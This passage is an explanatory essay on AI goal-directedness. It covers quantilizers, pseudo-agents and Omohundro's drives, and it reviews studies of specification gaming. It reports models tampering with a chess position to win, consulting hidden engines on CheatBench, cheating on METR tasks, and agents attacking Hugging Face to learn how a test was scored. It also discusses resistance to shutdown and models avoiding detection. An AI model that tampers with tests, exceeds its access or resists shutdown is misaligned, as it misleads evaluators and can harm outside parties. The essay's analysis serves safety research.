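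The broom's behavior therefore depends on how it searches for plans. A broom that considers familiar plans first will settle on using buckets and stop looking. A broom that picks at random from 1,000 acceptable plans, 900 of which involve a flood, will probably cause one. Soares warns that a system with a limited overall goal may contain subprocesses that maximize something else, such as the efficient use of memory. If a flood took less memory to plan, such a subprocess could lead the broom to choose it.

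A high threshold can also make things worse. If the designer asks for a 99.95% chance of success, four buckets no longer qualify, and the broom has to choose among the more drastic plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also objects that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because handing the task to one can be a very effective way to meet the threshold.

### Sampling from what people already do

The same MIRI post introduces a more precise proposal from Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers*. A *quantilizer* starts from a reference behaviour, such as the plans people might choose, each weighted by its probability. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original weight.

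Discarding the other plans means that the probabilities of those that remain must grow to add up to 1, which multiplies each of them by 1/*q*. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the resulting limit as

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*,

where *D*(*a*) is the probability of plan *a* under the reference behaviour and *Q*(*a*) is its probability under the quantilizer. With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that people would cause once in a million times can happen at most once in 10,000 times. This worst case occurs if every plan that leads to the disaster ranks in the top 1%.

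The limit applies equally to brilliant plans. The next table compares the disaster with move 37, which Google said a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making.

| *q* | Highest chance of the disaster | Highest chance of move 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

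A 0.01-quantilizer that ranked move 37 above every other move would still play it only 1% of the time. Making it play the move reliably would mean lowering *q* until the guarantee against the disaster was 100 times weaker. The chance of winning is also limited. If human players beat some opponent once in 1,000 games, a 0.01-quantilizer that samples from their ways of playing a whole game can beat that opponent at most once in ten. The quantilizer's divergence from the reference can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, whereas move 37 alone took AlphaGo up to 13.3 bits away from human play.

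Taylor proves a similar limit for harm in general. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times the expected harm from the reference behaviour, and no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the second result is the important one, since developers of language models already penalize departures from a starting policy. This result means that if a designer knows only that the reference behaviour is safe enough on average, quantilizing is the best choice for the worst case consistent with that knowledge.

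Carey puts the price of the guarantee into a formula. Let *U* be the value the designer has written down, and suppose that the unstated considerations can only subtract from it. If the people who demonstrate the task lose at most *k* to those considerations on average, the quantilizer's true value is at least

E[*U*] − *k*/*q*,

where the average is over the plans it samples. The idea, as *When to use quantilization* puts it, is that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. With invented figures, let *k* be 1 and let people's plans average 50 points. Imitation then guarantees 49. If the top tenth of plans average 70, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 70 − 10 = 60. If the top hundredth average 80, a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only 80 − 100 = −20. Selecting harder raises the expected score but can lower the guarantee, so the designer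 needs some idea of *k* to choose *q* well.

The guarantee disappears if the unstated considerations can add value without limit as well as subtract it. Some of people's plans might then be very beneficial and others very harmful, so that the plans look acceptable on average even though the top tenth contains only harmful ones. Carey shows that only plain imitation keeps a guarantee in this case.

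Taylor's paper also finds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. With one choice, a 0.01-quantilizer can make a given disaster 100 times as likely. With two separate choices, the factor can reach 10,000, and with three it can reach a million, which could make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. Sampling a whole plan at once avoids this multiplication, but then all the improvements in the plan have to share a single factor of 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the resulting policy, at least for problems with a finite number of states.

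The reference behaviour matters as much as *q*. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid delegating to a maximizer if delegation would be bizarre under the reference behaviour. Delegation may be bizarre for people filling cauldrons, but suppose an office already hands one job in a hundred to a powerful optimizing program, and that this option ranks highest. A 0.01-quantilizer modelled on the office would then delegate every time.

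Carey tested the idea in three simple environments where the score differed from the real aim. In a driving task, the score rewarded the car for being far to the right, so a program that maximized the score stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, so the maximizing program made it lean and fall over. In a pinball game, the maximizing program trapped the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault. To approximate quantilizers, he trained networks to copy the highest-scoring human recordings from sets of 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings.

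The quantilizers achieved the real aim better than the maximizing programs in all three environments, but mostly failed to beat networks that copied all the recordings without selecting any. Only the hopping robot with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, while the quantilizers in the other two tasks did somewhat worse. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, so it did not cover the hopping robot, which had the best result. These tests support quantilizing as a way to avoid the worst tricks, but give little evidence that it can also preserve much of the benefit of optimization. One author, replying to readers of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

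### Systems that don't take every opportunity

Quantilizers were proposed on the assumption that a designer has to restrain a maximizer. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful systems will be maximizers. She agrees that a consistent maximizer would have reason to control almost anything that affected its goal, unless, for example, the goal was easily satisfied or concerned only the near future. But a system can tend to bring about a result in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to secure it.

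Grace calls such systems *pseudo-agents*. Perfect maximizing would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent to some degree. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. *Weak pseudo-agents* make a desired result much more likely while behaving even less like maximizers than people do. One example is a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules.

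A broom could work the same way, with one rule to add water when the level is below the brim and another to stand still when it reaches the brim. It might fill the cauldron 99.9% of the time. The extra 0.0009 would still be available, but no part of the broom would search for it. This design removes the fourth assumption in the table, consistent maximizing, and leaves the goal unchanged.

Grace argues that one shouldn't expect her rule-following robot to find "new and strange routes" to its goal, because no process of optimizing for the goal produced its behaviour. AlphaGo's behaviour did come from optimizing for winning, both in training and in the search before each move, and it found a strange route in move 37. A program can also find strange routes without searching during play. The one that stumbled on the Q*bert bug reacted to the screen without planning ahead, but repeated selection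 for points had shaped its reactions. A system that seems only to react may therefore still react in strange ways if its designers selected its reactions by their results.

Move 37 doesn't show that AlphaGo was a consistent maximizer, though. AlphaGo misjudged game 4 badly, and KataGo, a stronger program, missed the ring attack until it was too late. Both programs missed chances to win at Go, the one setting where their training had rewarded winning. Their games provide even less evidence about opportunities outside Go, such as guarding a power supply, because neither training nor search ever compared such plans. AlphaGo shows that real systems can find strange routes to a goal, but it also fits Grace's view that a system can pursue a goal in one setting without developing a drive to secure it everywhere.

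Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would look for inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them, unless that took too many resources, until it behaved like a rational maximizer. In the 2008 talk, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel, and others could exploit the inconsistency.

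Grace agrees that there is some pressure toward consistent preferences but doubts that it always produces them. She describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It detects a conflict about oranges and pears and resolves it by ranking them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now ranks bananas, oranges and pears equally and prefers apples to bananas, but still prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones. How quickly a real system would become consistent, and how consistent it would have to be to cause a disaster, are empirical questions.

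Owners also have a commercial incentive to use systems that pursue an objective without supervision, because these save them work, but if strong maximizing tends to cause damage, they have a reason to stop short of it. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that developers will probably still build systems that are more agent-like than would be best for society, since some of the harm falls on other people. Her argument implies that consistent maximizing has to be shown for each system rather than assumed, but it doesn't rule out that someone will build a system that comes close.

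### Whether a chess program's goal extends beyond chess

A different criticism of Omohundro concerns the first two assumptions, that the system has a goal about the world and knowledge of it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. A chess program searches through chess moves, which don't include stealing a computer. More computing power would let it search further among those moves but would not add other kinds of action.

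The post argues that it begs the question to reply that designers could widen the search space. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. The danger in that case comes from abilities the designers gave the drone before it learned chess.

This is a good objection to treating an ordinary chess program as Omohundro's robot, but it leaves his conditional argument intact. He defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by acting in the world, so his robot has the wider search space from the start. His best-known reply to critics, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), came before the Utrecht post and addresses objections in general. It reduces the argument to the claim that a machine whose goal is good chess should try to stay on if it can't play while switched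 off. A program with no representation of being turned off can't use this reasoning, and the essay doesn't explain how it would acquire one. Omohundro calls for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems and considers a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares a great start.

In his 2017 talk, Soares comes closer to the Utrecht objection, though he doesn't mention it. As one possible safety measure, he suggests confining a system to a short list of approved domains that exclude any thinking about whether someone will shut it down. If that worked, the system would have no reason to resist shutdown, which is much the same argument the Utrecht post makes about chess programs. But Soares treats the narrow search space as something designers would have to choose and maintain, while the post treats it as inherent to chess programs. The two views could agree about an existing chess program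 and still differ on a more general system asked to play chess.

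## Checking whether the player can act outside the game

A program affects the world only through the actions open to it, whatever it searches through. The last check is to list those actions and what each one can change, which directly tests claim 3 of the argument.

A chess engine such as Stockfish has a short list of possible moves. Only 1,792 combinations of starting and ending squares match the way some piece moves. Counting each choice of new piece for a promoted pawn separately brings the total to 1,968. A Go program on a full-size board can choose one of 361 points, pass or resign. Other software then checks the choice against the rules and updates the board. It processes a bizarre legal move exactly like a familiar one, so no move can have a side effect off the board. Move 37 changed how people play Go only because people studied it and decided to copy it.

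A short list of actions doesn't guarantee safety, though. A missile operator deciding whether to press the launch button has only two options. The program that found the Q*bert bug had only a handful of joystick movements, and a designer who listed them all would still not have foreseen the sequence that triggered it. The damage stayed inside the game because the joystick controlled nothing else. The check therefore has to cover the effects of each action and of sequences of actions, including any effects outside the game.

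A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools such as a computer's command line. It has too many possible actions to list. A command of only 20 characters, drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard, can take about 4 × 10³⁹ forms, and one might delete a file while another might send an email. An inspector has to list the agent's permissions instead, such as which files it can change and which other machines it can reach.

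### Why chess engines are harmless

People who agree that Stockfish is harmless still disagree about why, and the reason matters for systems that can take more kinds of action. The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that training gives a chess program no aim beyond choosing good legal moves. After training, the program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't set traps for weaker players, look for more games to win, or object when its opponent makes an illegal move.

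The post's main argument is about how a pattern of behaviour extends to new situations. Two programs could choose the same move in every chess position, yet only one of them would bribe its opponent if it could. Training games could never reveal this difference, because neither program can offer a bribe in them. "Trying to win" describes how both programs play, but outside the game it describes only the briber. Nothing in training favours the briber, and according to the post, any part of the network devoted to the wider world would waste computing power.

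A MIRI staff member replied in the comments that chess systems are safe because they have "a very small action space", not because they lack goals. With so few outputs, a designer could generate them all in advance and check whether any was dangerous. A general system has far too many outputs for that. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that enough optimization would make a chess program dangerous. As they recalled, MIRI uses chess to answer the common objections that AI will never beat people at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long period. Chess programs are "existence proofs" that AI can do both.

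Some of the evidence in the post fits either explanation. A chess program that doesn't protest at an illegal move may have no way to output a protest. Traps are a better test because they consist of legal moves. KataGo's self-play training gives it little reason to set traps for weaker players, which suggests that even on the board, its aim is narrower than winning by any legal means. But a defender of the MIRI view could reply that KataGo does try to win, and plays as if its opponent were equally strong.

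The two sides also use the word "goal" differently. The post's author counts a system as having a goal if a simple description such as "trying to win" predicts its behaviour both in training and in the real world. The MIRI staff member treats this consistency as a matter of degree and agrees that today's general systems may not pursue their goals especially robustly.

### How MIRI uses the chess example

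The text under discussion, MIRI's *The Problem*, mostly supports the staff member's account. This 2025 introduction to the case that AI could cause human extinction defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, which requires no human-like desires. Its example is Stockfish, which no opponent can persuade to go easy and which changes its plans to get around any obstacle. MIRI adds that being goal-oriented is not sufficient for superintelligence, or Stockfish would already qualify.

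A later part of the text also uses chess as an analogy for what a superintelligence would do. It quotes Russell, who asks his audience to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines make better moves than people. MIRI then writes that a superintelligence would be trying to win at some unintended goal, "with the game board replaced with the physical universe". Stockfish captures pieces because this helps it win, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to take resources from people for the same reason. An existence proof can't support that prediction, but MIRI also argues for it separately, saying that long tasks in a surprising world require persistence and that companies want systems that can complete them.

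MIRI's *The Problem* argues that training doesn't reliably give a system the objective that its designers reward, and that the system will instead pursue unpredictable substitutes. The post's author similarly thinks that success on the board doesn't determine how the program behaves elsewhere, but concludes that the program has no simple goal there. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to have a goal, but the wrong one. MIRI also doesn't regard games as a good test of what a system would do with real power. It compares such a test to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

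The larger-chessboard analogy also has critics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that superhuman skill is not omnipotence. It estimates that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, has an Elo rating of about 3500. Starting without a queen should reduce that rating to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. A reader replies that the lesson depends on how rich the domain is, and that going from tic-tac-toe to chess to Go suggests a different conclusion. The missing queen also matters less if the player can do more than move pieces. For example, a program that can edit the file storing the position could put its queen back.

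### An observation that would separate the explanations

Giving Stockfish extra outputs would not settle the dispute, because neither side would be surprised if it failed to use them sensibly. Nothing in the engine relates a new output to winning. A better test would start with a language model that can already operate a computer. The post's author imagines training such a model on chess and predicts that it would play well without acquiring any "desire to win".

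Researchers could test the post's prediction by training two copies of a model to play equally well, one by rewarding it for winning with legal moves and the other by having it imitate good games. They would then give both copies a lost position and access to the computer running the game, and ask only for the next move. If the rewarded copy tampered with the game in, say, 30 of 100 trials and the imitator in 2, rewarding legal wins would have produced an aim that extended beyond legal moves, contrary to the prediction. If both copies tampered equally rarely, the rewarded copy would have had more actions available and not used them to win, which would support the prediction.

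The closest published evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). *Specification gaming* means scoring well by doing something that the designers or users didn't intend. The paper compares four pairs of language models across eight test settings. In one setting, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning, largely on problems with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Across the eight settings, the second model gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often than the first, depending on the pair.

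The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which is some evidence that training for success in one domain affects behaviour elsewhere. However, some models had also received rewards on a broader range of tasks, and some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The models may also have learned a habit of meeting whatever target the prompt sets, rather than a lasting wish to solve mathematics problems.

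### Chess with access to the computer

In early 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer running a chess game. The models had to beat Stockfish, which is far stronger at chess than any of them, and could reason in a text box before acting. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, describes what the models did with this access.

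According to TIME, the team tested seven models and ran hundreds of trials with each between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6% of all trials. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win but "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position in its own favour, and Stockfish resigned.

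The other five models were o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview. None of them tampered without a hint from the researchers, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered when given one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the hint as a statement that normal play would not succeed. It also lists o3, which is not among the seven models in TIME's report, as having tampered without a hint.

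Access to the computer therefore made tampering possible but didn't determine whether a model would try it. The study can't settle the dispute about chess engines, because the researchers told the models to win in the prompt, while the post's author and the MIRI staff member disagree about an aim that might come from training. Computer access did make the models more like Omohundro's chess robot, which could also act outside the game.

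The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers often change their models without announcing it, so the same test might give different results later. The team excluded early trials in which o1-preview tampered more often, because its rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. R1's figures may be too low, since heavy demand made the service unstable and limited the model's thinking time.

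Some readers objected that the task was ambiguous. The models were told to win against a powerful engine and had general access to a computer, so they might reasonably have treated the task as a computing puzzle. Defenders replied that specification gaming always exploits ambiguous instructions. Both points seem right. The study shows that some models will use methods the researchers didn't intend, but it is weaker evidence that they will break a rule they understand.

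Other researchers object to the study's narrow scope. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the chess test a toy setting, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests confined to one task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" more generally for relying on anecdotes, as studies of ape language did in the 1970s. Palisade's counts from hundreds of trials are better evidence than anecdotes, but the o1-preview remark about not winning fairly is a single case, and the counts don't show how common such reasoning was.

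### Newer models and a one-sentence change

Newer models also cheat at board games, though no 2026 test repeats Palisade's exactly. In a September 2026 post, Dean Valentine reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable still cheated on simple variants of the 2025 tests, including a chess task. His prompt asked them to beat the best available chess algorithms. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CheatBench* that this wording leaves it unclear whether a model may use a chess engine. When they changed one sentence, asking the models instead to demonstrate their chess ability "with other players", cheating fell sharply, which supports their argument that the original prompt was ambiguous.

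CheatBench also includes chess and Go tasks. The model starts from a favourable position against another language model, so an honest win looks possible. The context makes clear that the model should choose its own moves, but a file on the computer reveals how to contact a strong engine. Using the engine counts as cheating, but finding the file does not. The next table shows how often nine agents tried to cheat in these games, alongside their overall scores across ten kinds of task.

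| Agent | Cheating attempts in board games | Overall cheating score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but cheated in most of the other tasks, so good behaviour in one kind of task is a poor guide to behaviour in others. Cheating rates also depend on the software through which a model acts. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate in the board games rose from 25% to 57.5% when it used a general-purpose tool instead of its developer's own, while Kimi K3's rate fell after the same kind of change. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

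The high rates are more striking because the starting position was favourable. The o1-preview model could hardly have beaten its opponent honestly, but many of the newer agents sought help in games they might have won anyway. Seeking help still serves the goal of a model that optimizes only for winning, because a strong engine makes a likely win more certain.

### Whether a tampered game is still a win

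The final board in a CheatBench game could look completely ordinary, since every move may be legal. The game would differ from a fair one in who chose the moves. In the Palisade game, o1-preview changed the position itself, so it won only in the sense that the scoring program recorded a win. Most people care how a player wins, so a description of the outcome that omits the tampering is not detailed enough.

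The win alone might arouse suspicion. If a language model playing honestly would beat Stockfish once in a million games, a single win has a surprisal of about 20 bits, more than move 37's 13.3. But any dishonest player might think of o1-preview's method. Human players have moved pieces while their opponent wasn't looking, or secretly consulted an engine. AlphaGo, by contrast, won legitimately with moves that people would hardly consider.

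The tampering fits much of the four-claim argument on a small scale. The recorded result didn't depend on whether the model played fairly, the model could use its computer access to change the position, and doing so raised its chance of a recorded win. But the method was familiar, so it only weakly supports claim 1, and the outcome was not extreme. Further changes to the board would have gained nothing once Stockfish had resigned, and the harm was limited to one spoiled game on a test computer.

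How an evaluator treats such wins can greatly change a measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids.

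| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes rather than failures makes the estimate at least 24 times as long. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

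### How far these cases are from catastrophe

Cheating on a test can also harm people outside it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents trying to get a passing score on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a real company, mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

This is much stronger evidence for claim 3 than any board game provides, because the agents' actions affected people who had no part in the test. It is still far from the human extinction that *The Problem* predicts, which would require a system that could overpower human institutions and prevent people from stopping it. Palisade's researchers made a similar distinction about their chess study. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports their view that AI had not reached the stage of Skynet, the fictional system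 that takes over the world in the *Terminator* films.

METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this judgment partly on benchmark results from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.
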